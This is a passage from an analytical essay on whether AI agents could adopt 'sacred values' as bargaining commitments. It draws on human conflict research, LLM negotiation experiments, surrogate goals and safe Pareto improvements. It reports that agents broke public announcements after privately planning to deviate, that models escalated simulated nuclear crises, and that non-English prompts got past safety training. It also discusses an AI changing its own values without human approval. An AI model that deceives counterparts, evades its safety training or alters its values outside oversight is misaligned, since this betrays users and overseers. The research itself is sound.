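Klocek (2015), in *In Good Faith?*, summarises several studies that use data on wars to answer this question. Isak Svensson found in 2007 that since the Cold War, civil wars in which a party made explicit religious demands were significantly less likely than others to end in a negotiated settlement. Whether the parties belonged to different religious traditions made no difference by itself. This fits the idea that a sacred claim impedes a deal more than a difference of faith does. But Russell Leng and Patrick Regan, who compared over 700 attempts at mediation between 1945 and 1995, found that differences in religious identity significantly hindered mediators. Toft found that religious wars also tend to last longer, which would be expected if events central to people's sacred values feel closer to them in time, as Sheikh, Ginges and Atran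 reported.

Other researchers dispute these results. Lindgren and Sonnenschein (2021), in *Bloody, Intense, and Durable*, say the conclusion that religious conflicts are harder to resolve is unreliable. *Sacred violence or strategic faith?*, a 2016 article about religion and violence in armed conflict, points to poor measures of religion's role and possible causation in both directions. For instance, a rebel group in a bitter war might adopt religious language to recruit fighters. The war would then have made the claim sacred, and its bitterness would explain both the religious language and the failure to settle.

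Classification is another problem. Bormann, Cederman and Vogt (2024), in *Getting Religion Wrong*, ask what researchers should compare religious wars with, as part of an exchange with Toft over whether religious civil war has become more common. Svensson and Nilsson (2018), in *Disputes over the Divine*, introduced a dataset covering 1975 to 2015 that records the issue at stake, the parties' religious identities and their religious claims separately, which should make it easier to distinguish their effects.

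Even a perfect count of wars would leave out the disputes in which one side gave way before any fighting. Suppose there are 100 disputes over sacred claims and 100 over ordinary ones. Of the sacred disputes, 70 end without war, and 6 of the 30 wars end in a deal. Of the ordinary disputes, 50 end without war, and 20 of the 50 wars end in a deal. Someone who studied only the wars would find that sacred ones end in a deal half as often, 20% against 40%. But across all the disputes, 76 of the sacred ones end either without war or in a deal, compared with 70 of the ordinary ones.

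When a bargainer's commitment succeeds, the opponent concedes early, so these successes would be missing from data on human conflicts. The settlement rate also doesn't measure who got the better terms.

Klocek suggests that the government may be the side refusing to compromise, though most of these studies assume it is the religious rebels. He thinks many officials see religion as inherently violent and irrational, and so expect talks with religious opponents to fail. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos undermined a 1976 agreement with Muslim separatists by setting up his own regional government in Mindanao and handpicking its leaders. In Cyprus, before the last of three meetings between the British governor and Archbishop Makarios, the colonial secretary wrote that there was no chance of an agreement. The British deported the archbishop soon afterwards. Klocek accepts that such cases don't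 show a systematic bias.

If he is right, a reputation for sacred values can backfire. Once B believes that A will never accept less than 70 units, B may conclude that A is a fanatic who can't be trusted even after getting 70, and never ask whether A would let B have the other 30.

### What carries over to adopted sacred values

An AI agent that adopted a sacred value to win 70 units could be easier or harder to deal with than a settler or a refugee. It might feel no outrage at an offer of money. B could then offer a side payment without making things worse, although A would still refuse it if its value were strict.

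Symbolic concessions would probably work less well with AI agents. An apology can move people because they want recognition for what they have suffered, and the other side may give up little by offering one. An agent that wants 70 units because 70 is more than 50 has no use for an apology. Human conflicts over sacred claims may therefore be open to small concessions that would not work on such an agent, unless its designer gave it a value that recognition could satisfy.

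Group identity matters too. Fearon and Goddard both trace indivisibility largely to the audiences that leaders must satisfy, but a single AI system has no followers. Its firmness would have to come from its own goals or from people who have come to share its claim. For example, if a state's AI delegate treats a province as untradeable, the public could come to agree after years of hearing the delegate defend that position.

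The people in these studies also didn't choose their values for a particular negotiation. An agent that can choose which claims to make sacred will tend to pick those it expects the other side to concede. Its record might then look better than that of human movements, which often hold sacred what their strongest rivals want. But it would still face opponents who remember how human zealots have behaved. If B's officials believe that nobody can reason with a party that calls its claims sacred, they may prepare for a fight as soon as A declares one.

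## How do today's AI agents handle threats and binding commitments?

Language models already bargain and play strategic games against each other in experiments. Few of these experiments were designed to study sacred values, but they show whether agents bind themselves to get a better deal, hold firm even when it leaves them worse off, or give way. Developers replace models within months, so results from 2025 describe older systems.

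### Refusing a bad offer

In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects a low offer gives up money to stand by a claim. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that language models, like people, tend to reject low offers unless the prompt tells them to act as purely rational maximisers. If one instruction can remove the refusal, it resembles a spending limit that a board sets for its agent more than a sacred value.

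In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), agents with profiles based on a survey of human values offered an average of 41 units out of 100, about what people offer, and often rejected low offers. But *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models and found that only one matched the average human offer of 40%. So an opponent can't assume that a model will reject the offers a person would reject.

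Some models give way easily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could earn as much as people did, but they made concessions to get their proposals accepted, while people mostly kept to exchanges they thought fair. Instructions also matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), an experiment on supply-chain bargaining, cautions that the shares its agents won reflect their prompts and don't measure a built-in bargaining style.

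### Announcements and empty promises

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do what they announce. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced a move and then chose a move, which did not have to match the announcement.

The same model could be honest in one game and deceptive in another. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game where diners split the bill equally, but 15.3% in one where everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in the effort game, but broke 61.9% in a game where one player must take a loss to save the whole group. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents had already described the deviation in their private plans more than 90% of the time.

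When Shi and colleagues mixed different models, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. So if A announces that 70 units are sacred, one model might concede to a bluff, while another might ignore a real commitment and end up in a fight.

An agent may also promise something it has no means of doing. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" although it won't run again until the user writes. They sent 293 requests for later action to four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and varied the tools available. When the models had no tools or information about their limits, 45.9% of their replies contained an empty promise or a similar failure. The rate for a frontier model,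 GPT-6.1 Sol, was 4.4%, though that model also judged the replies, including its own. Telling the open-weight models what they could not do cut their failures nearly in half.

The agents made these promises to users and had no bargaining advantage to gain from them, but threats can be empty in the same way. Suppose A says it will refuse every offer below 70 for the next year, but it keeps no memory between conversations. B can repeat a rejected offer in the next conversation. Tang and colleagues point out that such a promise is already empty when the agent makes it, so B could detect it by checking A's tools and memory, without understanding A's goals.

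### Commitments that need everyone's consent

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models devices that actually bound them. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Without any device, all six models defected in this game and in three other social dilemmas.

One device was a contract that moves payments between the players depending on what they do. If both agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2, a lone defector keeps only 1 and the cooperator gets 2, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Another was a mediator that plays for anyone who delegates their decision to it. It can cooperate when both players delegate and defect when only one does. Contracts and mediators produced more cooperation than repeating the game or letting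 players see each other's past behaviour.

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had reinforcement-learning agents, not language models, learn to make binding commitments by trial and error. In their Markov Commitment Game, each agent proposes its own next action, sees the other proposals, and then accepts or rejects the joint plan. The plan is binding only if every agent accepts it; otherwise, they are all free to act as they like.

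During training, each agent took into account how its proposals affected the others' willingness to commit. Agents trained this way earned more than agents that learned independently or trained with contracts or a mediator. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, under their rule, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

A could not use this device to force B to accept 30 units, because a demand for 70 would bind A only if B agreed to it. In both studies, the agents bound themselves so that cooperation would be safe, and neither study tested a commitment that one side imposes on the other.

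### Reading an opponent's program

Inspecting A's program helps B only if B understands the code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested this skill by having language models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled all the names.

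That may not be accurate enough for bargaining. Suppose again that one in ten agents demanding 70 has really bound itself, and that B classifies both bound agents and bluffers correctly 88% of the time. Of every 1,000 agents, B would classify 88 of the 100 bound ones as bound, but also 108 of the 900 bluffers. An agent that B classifies as bound is therefore still more likely to be bluffing, so B should hold out. Newer models probably read code better, but real agents are also much harder to read than these short programs.

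In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Over ten stages, each agent saw its opponent's code and rewrote its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to maximise it without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents' programs became simpler and mostly returned cooperation for cooperation instead of analysing the opponent's code. Since every agent could rewrite its program after each stage, no program committed its author beyond that stage.

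### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

DiGiovanni lists Project Kahn, a simulated nuclear crisis, as a possible setting for planned tests of how models bargain. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used it to run 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, including one game for each model against itself. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

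The models often reasoned about commitment in the way Schelling describes. The table gives their results against other models.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games with explicit reasoning about commitment | Turns treating unpredictability as a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 62% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 71% | 29% |

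No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level move, which could be anything from an alert to a strike. The threats that did work usually came from players that had already shown they would follow through.

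A gains from adopting a sacred claim only if B concedes more than two-thirds of the time, so A would lose if opponents gave in to such claims as rarely as this. But no player in these games could bind itself, so the results don't show how the models would respond to an opponent that clearly could not back down.

Credible signals did not prevent escalation. When Claude played itself, each side considered the other's signals highly credible, yet the game reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and ended in a knockout on turn 7. GPT-5.2's credibility hurt it in games without a deadline. It signalled restraint and then acted accordingly, so opponents expected no response and escalated.

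With a deadline approaching, GPT-5.2 sometimes abandoned this restraint. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign, just after Gemini had cited GPT-5.2's record of backing down. The simulation's random accident feature then escalated the campaign to full nuclear war. Payne suspects that safety training caused the original restraint, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. The restraint resembled a pseudo-sacred value that an agent gives up when the alternative is certain defeat.

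Gemini's record somewhat supports the idea that unpredictability is a weaker bargaining tool than firmness on one known point. However, Payne's briefing described one of the two national leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini may partly have been playing its role. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, and each model played only a few games of each type. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all the simulations were in English and asks whether models would show more restraint in other languages.

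### Can a safety rule work as a commitment?

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as for help making a biological weapon, no matter what the user offers. In this respect the refusals resemble sacred values, but their purpose is to prevent harm, and they apply whether or not the model is bargaining with anyone.

An AI delegate's fixed rule against disclosing personal data could still affect a bargain. Suppose B demands half of the 100 units and also A's customer records, and threatens to fight if it doesn't get both. If losing the records would leave A 20 units worse off, a flexible A would hand them over and end up with 30, which is better than 10 from a fight. If A's delegate has the fixed rule, B must choose between 50 units without the records and 10 from a fight, so it does better to drop the demand for records. The rule works like the instructions of Schelling's board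 of directors, although nobody wrote it to gain leverage. But it doesn't stop B from asking for 70 units instead.

A prohibition can also weaken the side bound by it. If everyone knows that A's delegate is never allowed to attack, B has less to fear from failed talks and can demand more, as GPT-5.2's opponents did.

B may find a developer's rule easier to check than a private commitment, because it can test another copy of the same model before the talks. But training doesn't make a rule unbreakable. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* cites research in which prompts in languages other than English got past models' safety mechanisms. A might also invent a rule, such as a developer's ban on accepting less than 70 units. B can consider whether the supposed rule also applies when it brings A no advantage, since a real safety rule will sometimes prevent A from making a deal it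 wants.

### Would a model refuse every price?

Published tests of whether language models refuse to trade away any value are hard to find, as are tests of whether such refusals change what others offer. Some related studies measure how models weigh values against each other. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) used dilemmas from online advice forums and found that models consistently put exploration and growth above benevolence and connection. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a model of polite speech to estimate how language models balance competing aims. Neither study shows whether a model would keep refusing to trade away a value as the offer rose.

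An experiment could offer a model increasing amounts to give up something it calls sacred, then reword the trade or replace the certain loss with a tiny risk. A model that refuses every offer but accepts the tiny risk for a modest gain would be treating the sacred thing as tradable, as many people did in Baron and Leshner's experiments.

The researchers could then randomly assign pairs of models to five conditions and have them play the 100-unit bargain. In the last three, software would reject any deal that gave A less than 70.

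| Condition | Can A accept less than 70? | What B learns before bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | Yes | Nothing |
| Bluff | Yes | A says 70 units are sacred |
| Hidden commitment | No | Nothing |
| Visible commitment | No | A's claim and the software that enforces it |
| Visible and adopted | No | The same, and that A chose the rule to win a larger share |

Comparing the bluff with the visible commitment would show whether proof changes B's offers. Comparing the last two conditions would show whether B resists values that A manufactured. The researchers would have to include failed bargains in A's average, since a commitment can raise A's share of the deals it makes while leaving it worse off overall. They would also need many bargains, because if B conceded in about two-thirds of 100, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, too wide to tell whether the commitment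 helped A.

In a final version, A could choose whether to install the software. This would show whether a model makes a claim non-negotiable to gain leverage when nobody has told it to. If B had the same choice, the experiment would also show how often both sides commit and end up with 10 units each.

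## Can surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements limit the damage?

If A and B have each bound themselves to demand 70 of the 100 units, they fight and each ends up with 10. To prevent this, each could promise to withdraw its demand if the other's demand conflicts with it. But DiGiovanni points out that an opponent could exploit such a promise by demanding more. Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements leave the demands unchanged and are meant to make a clash less harmful.

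### Threatening to burn money

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something its owner cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the following year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

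*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice wants Bob out of the local market and threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers.

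Bob can instruct his agent to care about Alice burning $100 as much as it cares about her spending $100 on the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. Suppose the agent gives in to 60% of threats, and the adverts would cost Bob $500. If Alice threatens adverts, she gets her way 60% of the time and spends $100 the rest of the time, and the adverts cost Bob $200 on average. If she threatens to burn the money, she does equally well, but Bob avoids the $200 loss.

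But Alice has no reason to prefer the new threat. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of adverts, but if Alice has never heard of surrogate goals, this changes how the agent responds to her ordinary threats. DiGiovanni considers giving the threatener a small discount. For example, the agent could take the burning of $100 as seriously as $110 worth of adverts, so Alice could apply the same pressure for less money, though she might then demand slightly more.

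Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in to threats, but that would leave Alice worse off. She has less reason to resist a surrogate goal, which doesn't make her worse off. With a surrogate goal, Bob also doesn't need to work out how much Alice could extort from him, as he would if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

### Better in every case

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It can be hard to find one that both parties recognise, because each may expect to do well without it. In the game of Chicken, for example, a coin toss to decide who swerves looks like a bad deal to a driver who is sure the other will swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, credit Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) with a way around this problem, the safe Pareto improvement. It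 changes how the parties play so that each does at least as well as before, however they would have played the original game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which the second player in a game of Chicken can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never concede by default, since swerving always gives them more. But the payoffs from conceding total 8, and no other outcome totals more than 6, so both players could gain by sharing the extra. They agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and commit in advance to what they will do for each pair of words. The table lists the first player's payoff and then the second's.

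| What the players choose | Playing directly | Playing on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and receives 3 units from the first. If both write "dare", a lottery gives them a 5 in 12 chance of crashing, and otherwise both swerve.

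Every payoff in the paper version of the game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. Halving all of a player's payoffs and adding a constant doesn't change which risks that player is willing to take, so each player should write down whatever it would have done in the original game and expect the other to do the same. They don't need to agree on who would have swerved, because in every row both do at least as well as in the original game.

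This method doesn't help with the 100-unit bargain. Unless both parties commit, they share all 100 units, so neither can gain without taking something from the other. A's payoffs of 30, 50 and 70 therefore have to stay the same, and any rescaling that keeps 30 and 70 fixed also keeps the payoff from a fight at 10 units.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is to sell an outsider a bet on what the players write. Suppose A and B would each have committed half the time, so the outsider expects them to clash a quarter of the time. A and B write "commit" or "flexible" on paper, never fight, and divide the 100 units according to a table like this one.

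| What A and B write | A and B get without the bet | A and B get with the bet | The outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flexible | 50, 50 | 56, 56 | Pays 12 |
| Only A commits | 70, 30 | 70, 42 | Pays 12 |
| Only B commits | 30, 70 | 42, 70 | Pays 12 |
| Both commit | 10, 10 | 28, 28 | Receives 44 |

With the bet, each payoff is 0.7 times the old one plus 21, so A and B have the same reasons to commit as before. They average 49 units each instead of 40, and the outsider makes an average profit of 2. The outsider must trust that A and B haven't secretly agreed never to clash, since A and B would then collect 12 units every time. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that improvements of this kind exist in essentially every game whose payoffs don't always add up to the same total.

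### Honouring the result of a war that nobody fights

In a simulated conflict, the parties bargain as they would have anyway, but agree beforehand that if the talks fail they will simulate the war and abide by the result. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent, along with "counting coup", a custom in which Plains Indian warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

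DiGiovanni describes simulated conflict as a form of renegotiation. A renegotiation program follows its owner's original strategy unless it gets into a conflict with another such program. Each program then proposes an outcome that both would prefer to the conflict, and they accept it if their proposals match. In his example, two agents bargain over the values of their successor, and the agent that demands 80% will set off a doomsday device if the other insists on half. Their programs could both propose that each side try to take over without using the device. The agents would still fight, but less destructively.

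A and B could simulate the war instead of fighting it. If they are equally strong and the winner of the simulation takes all 100 units, each gets 50 on average rather than 10.

### Cheaper failure and bolder demands

But the simulation also gives B a reason to stop conceding. B used to accept 30 units from a committed A because a fight would have left it with 10. If failure is now worth 50 to B on average, B does better by refusing. So besides promising to honour the simulation, the parties need to bargain as if failure would still leave them with only 10.

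If they don't, a partial improvement can leave both worse off. Suppose a less destructive clash leaves each party with 25 units. In the Chicken version of the bargain, each party would now commit with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, so they would clash 64% of the time instead of 25%, and each would average 34 units instead of 40. If both parties respond to less destructive clashes in this way, they gain only if a clash leaves each with more than 40 units.

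Parties could try to prevent this by delegating the negotiation. For example, each could pay its lawyer as though losing a simulated war were as bad as losing a real one. The lawyers would then have no reason to bargain more aggressively, even if they knew about the simulation. But the parties might hire tougher lawyers. This could happen without anyone intending it, because once failed negotiations were less harmful, parties that happened to choose tough lawyers would do better, and others would copy them.

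The problem is smaller if an agent modifies itself all at once, so that the new goals guide everything it does afterwards. It is larger for a company that will use surrogate goals in 20 years and makes thousands of decisions about training its AI systems in the meantime. Each of those decisions could make the systems slightly bolder, because the company knows it won't suffer the worst consequences.

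### Would each party agree to take part?

A device that would benefit everyone if they all adopted it may still not appeal to each party separately. DiGiovanni gives three reasons why an agent might not adopt one. Opponents who also adopt the device might demand more from the agent, and so might opponents who refuse to adopt it. The parties might also insist on different devices and end up fighting over which to use.

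The agent can deal with bolder demands from participants by joining only if they don't raise their demands. DiGiovanni considers two standards that opponents might apply for what counts as raising a demand. Under participation independence, A demands what it would have demanded if B hadn't taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, A demands what it would have demanded if it had known, before choosing its demand, that B wouldn't take part.

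In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of the prize whether or not its counterpart takes part, which satisfies participation independence. But it would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart would stay out, so it fails foreknowledge independence. In our bargain, suppose A demands 60 units because it expects B to join, while B demands 50 and stays out. They fight for real and get 10 each, although they would have split the prize evenly if A had not counted on the device.

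Participation independence is enough to protect a counterpart that is deciding whether to join, since A would make the same demand if the counterpart refused. Foreknowledge independence also protects A and anyone who never joins, because it keeps A's demands the same as they would have been without the device. DiGiovanni isn't sure whether counterparts would insist on this stricter standard, and calls both definitions provisional.

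### A guarantee no better than surrender

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each party would choose to take part in a safe Pareto improvement without trusting the others' goodwill. The parties submit programs that can read one another, as in program equilibrium. Each program keeps its original bargaining strategy but adds a list of fallback outcomes it would accept instead of conflict.

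Suppose a war would leave A and B with −40 units each, which is worse than giving up the whole prize and getting 0. A lists only fallbacks that give B no more than 0, so B can't do better by provoking a war than by surrendering. B does the same for A. Both lists then include the outcome in which each gets 0, perhaps by leaving the prize untouched. The programs pick this outcome, which leaves each party 40 units better off than a war would. Because the lists overlap, the parties don't have to bargain in advance over a single fallback.

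DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that this method guarantees each party at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome, and that renegotiation can't guarantee more. This guarantee would matter a great deal in a nuclear war, but it doesn't help in our original bargain, where a fight leaves each party with 10 units, which is already better than surrendering everything.

The proof assumes that A doesn't expect its offer of a fallback to make B bargain harder. The justification is that A can withdraw the fallback from any opponent that does bargain harder, so B wouldn't gain. But DiGiovanni now says that the paper's second algorithm needs reworking because, as Lukas Finnveden pointed out, it offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves B with little to lose by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni thinks a conditional offer would solve the problem but hasn't yet confirmed this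 formally.

A second doubt is that B might base its demands on a crude test, such as whether A uses these devices at all, because it worries that an opponent could exploit a more detailed one. An opponent that has opted out might then bargain harder with everyone who takes part.

The proof also assumes that each party can check how the other's program would have responded to different opponents, and that the parties choose their programs independently. An agent that goes first may be able to influence what the other does, so their choices may not be independent. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't need independent choices, but says this needs more careful checking.

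Choosing among devices is harder when the parties want more than the guarantee. Suppose A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a real war and B thinks the two are evenly matched. A wants a lottery that gives it a 70% chance of the prize, and B wants a coin toss. Both may prefer either lottery to war but still fail to agree on one.

DiGiovanni also discusses a gap that Oesterheld identified in the theory. Showing that a device improves on the parties' default behaviour doesn't show that it is their best option. Bob does better with an agent that has a surrogate goal than with an ordinary one that sometimes gives in to Alice, but he might prefer one that never gives in.

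### Teaching language models to fear burned money

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could give language models a surrogate goal. They built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a threat to burn money that would cost the threatener the same. The model had to either give in or refuse. They wanted it to respond to each threat to burn money as it would to the ordinary one.

One of the four methods compared was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples that paired the burned-money threats with the model's original responses to the ordinary ones.

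The third method broke the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, for example by replacing the burned money with hostile adverts. A fresh copy of the model then responded to the rewritten scenario without knowing about the change. The fourth method was the same, except that a model fine-tuned for the task did the rewriting.

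They separated the steps because a model that knows a threat is harmless to its user may be less inclined to give in. Bob's agent has to respond to burned money as though it were a real loss, even if it can work out that it isn't. A copy that sees only the rewritten threat can't tell that the actual threat is harmless.

Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step method matched the models' original responses about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects, as one would expect, since a scenario without a burned-money threat goes to the model unchanged. Fine-tuning and prompting caused serious side effects in some tests with some models.

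Oesterheld and colleagues checked, for example, whether the agents tried to stop money from being burned when nobody was making a threat, because an agent that cares about burned money in every situation might spend its owner's resources on preventing it. They also added threats to do something that affected neither goal, and ran standard tests of mathematics, coding and truthfulness.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, so newer models may behave differently. The models also only had to say whether they gave in. If an agent could write to the police, for instance, its response to the imaginary adverts would need translating back into a suitable response to burned money. More importantly, the experiment tested only how the target responds, not whether a threatener would switch from adverts to burning money.

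DiGiovanni's research agenda includes tests of whether models endorse commitments that would make these devices impossible to use later. The Center on Long-Term Risk published the agenda in April 2026, after a workshop in February. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center has since reported on initial tests, and a shortage of staff is limiting its progress. DiGiovanni adds that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when they have plenty of background material.

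### Why would the threatener believe it?

Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that a surrogate goal works only if Alice trusts that Bob's agent cares about burned money as much as about the adverts. She has reason to doubt this, since Bob would benefit if his agent secretly ignored threats to burn money. The three-step method might be easier to check than fine-tuning, because Alice could read the short program that passes text between the steps. She would still need to know that Bob hadn't added a step to overrule the answer.

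Some safe Pareto improvements need less trust. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises, such as not using a certain weapon, whose breach others can detect by watching the game, without inspecting a player's code. But detecting a breach afterwards is little use if the player who broke the promise has already won everything that matters.

A surrogate goal may also attract threats from people who could not have made the original one. Someone without access to newspapers or social media can't easily run hostile adverts, but anyone with $100 can burn it. Bob's agent should therefore take a threat to burn money seriously only if the threatener could also have run the adverts at that price. This makes the agent harder to exploit, but it has to judge what each threatener could have done.

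### Applying this to sacred claims

Sacred claims make surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements harder to use because someone who holds such a claim may not accept a substitute for fighting. If A and B each hold a claim to 70 of the 100 units sacred, a simulated war leaves their demands as incompatible as before, and the loser would have to hand over units it holds sacred.

As with a coin toss for a shrine, A will agree to this only if its sacred value allows a procedure it might lose. B may also expect A to break its word after losing, unless something outside A's control transfers the units.

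The guarantee from DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé is also weaker for holders of sacred values, because it protects a party only from outcomes worse than complete surrender. Someone who thinks surrendering a shrine is worse than dying in a war considers few outcomes worse than surrender, so the guarantee may not protect them at all.

Surrogate goals might work better against extortion. The agent that will protect its valley at any price could adopt one against C, the third party that can flood the valley at a cost of 1 unit. The agent would treat C's burning of 1 unit as if it were a flood. C could then threaten to burn the unit instead, and the valley would survive even if the agent couldn't pay. But the agent would be no less willing to pay. It would give up to 100 units to stop C from burning one, so C could still take everything else it owns.

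Even this might offend human believers, since people who are outraged when someone compares a sacred thing with money may be equally outraged by a rule that equates burning banknotes with ruining a holy place. The designer of an AI system could build the rule in from the start, and the system might then have no such objection.

An agent A that made its claim sacred to gain bargaining power has a further reason to refuse a simulated conflict, because its opponent B is less likely to give in when failing to agree does less damage. A should therefore want B to promise to concede exactly when it would have conceded to avoid a real fight. But A can't easily check whether B keeps this promise, because if B refuses to concede, A never finds out what B would have done in the face of a real fight.

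Timing may matter most. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. An agent that adopts the surrogate goal first will set its demands while it cares about the threats they may provoke. If it sets its demands first, knowing that it will adopt the goal later, it can be reckless with little harm to itself. An agent can't lower a sacred claim afterwards, so if it makes 70 units sacred before adopting a surrogate goal, B may refuse to go along with the goal for this reason.

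An agent with a sacred value may also refuse to replace a real war with a simulated one. Before adopting the value, A would agree to the replacement, since it would average 50 units instead of 10 if the demands clashed. Afterwards, it might see the same agreement as a plan for giving up sacred units. A could avoid this by adopting a value that lets it accept less than 70 units only after losing a simulated war to an opponent bound by the same rule. It would have to include this exception from the start, because it would be unwilling to consider one later.

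A developer can cause a similar problem by accident if, as in DiGiovanni's example, it requires human approval before its AI can change its own values. If a war between AIs killed all the humans, nobody could give approval, and the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it can't reach any humans. That exception would not help an AI that already rejects the surrogate goal because of its sacred claim.

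## How have sacred claims been reinterpreted, softened or traded away?

People have often compromised on claims they once called absolute, but they seldom said the claims were no longer sacred. More often, someone with authority reinterpreted what the value required, and its holders kept describing it in the same words.

### Finding an excuse to retreat

Backing down makes a party's later commitments harder to believe, so Schelling argues that a party needs an excuse for conceding. Ideally, the excuse is a reinterpretation of its original commitment that also convinces the opponent. He calls this casuistry.

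A party can also give its opponent an excuse to back down from a pledge. Suppose a union has pledged to accept nothing less than a wage rise in line with productivity. If the employer shows that "productivity" has several meanings, the union's leaders can settle for less, because their members can no longer tell whether the leaders broke the pledge. In return, the employer gives up the right to treat the settlement as a sign of weakness, because, Schelling reasons, the leaders won't concede if the employer stands to gain too much from the precedent.

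Suppose A has called 70 of 100 units sacred but would now like to accept an even split. If A would lose 45 units in later bargains by backing down, because other opponents would stop believing its claims, the split is worth only 5 to A, and A prefers the 10 it gets from a fight. If B helps A describe the split as consistent with A's principle, and this cuts the later loss to 15, the split is worth 35 and A accepts. B gets 50 instead of 10, but it can't tell everyone that A gave in.

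During the Second World War, the US government promised to accept nothing less than "unconditional surrender" from Japan, whose government and people insisted on keeping their Emperor. According to Atran and Axelrod's *Reframing Sacred Values*, American leaders kept the phrase but made clear that the Emperor could keep his title and liberty.

Éamon de Valera, who led the Irish republicans opposed to the 1921 treaty with Britain, found an excuse of this kind for himself. The treaty required members of the new Irish parliament to swear to be faithful to the king, which republicans saw as a betrayal of the republic they had proclaimed. They fought and lost a civil war over the treaty, and for five years their elected members refused to take their seats. After gunmen killed a government minister in July 1927, the government introduced a law to bar candidates who would not promise to take the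 oath.

De Valera and his party, Fianna Fáil, then declared the oath an empty formula. That August he signed the book that contained it, after moving the Bible aside and telling the clerk he was taking no oath. The government accepted his signature as compliance, while his supporters could believe he had sworn nothing. Fianna Fáil took its 44 seats, won power in 1932 and abolished the oath a year later. The Irish Republican Army and what was left of Sinn Féin, de Valera's former party, continued to reject the parliament.

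A value that can be reinterpreted to excuse yielding is a weaker commitment. An agent that wants B to believe it will never yield would choose a value with only one reading, and so lose the option of retreating through reinterpretation.

### Postponing the claim

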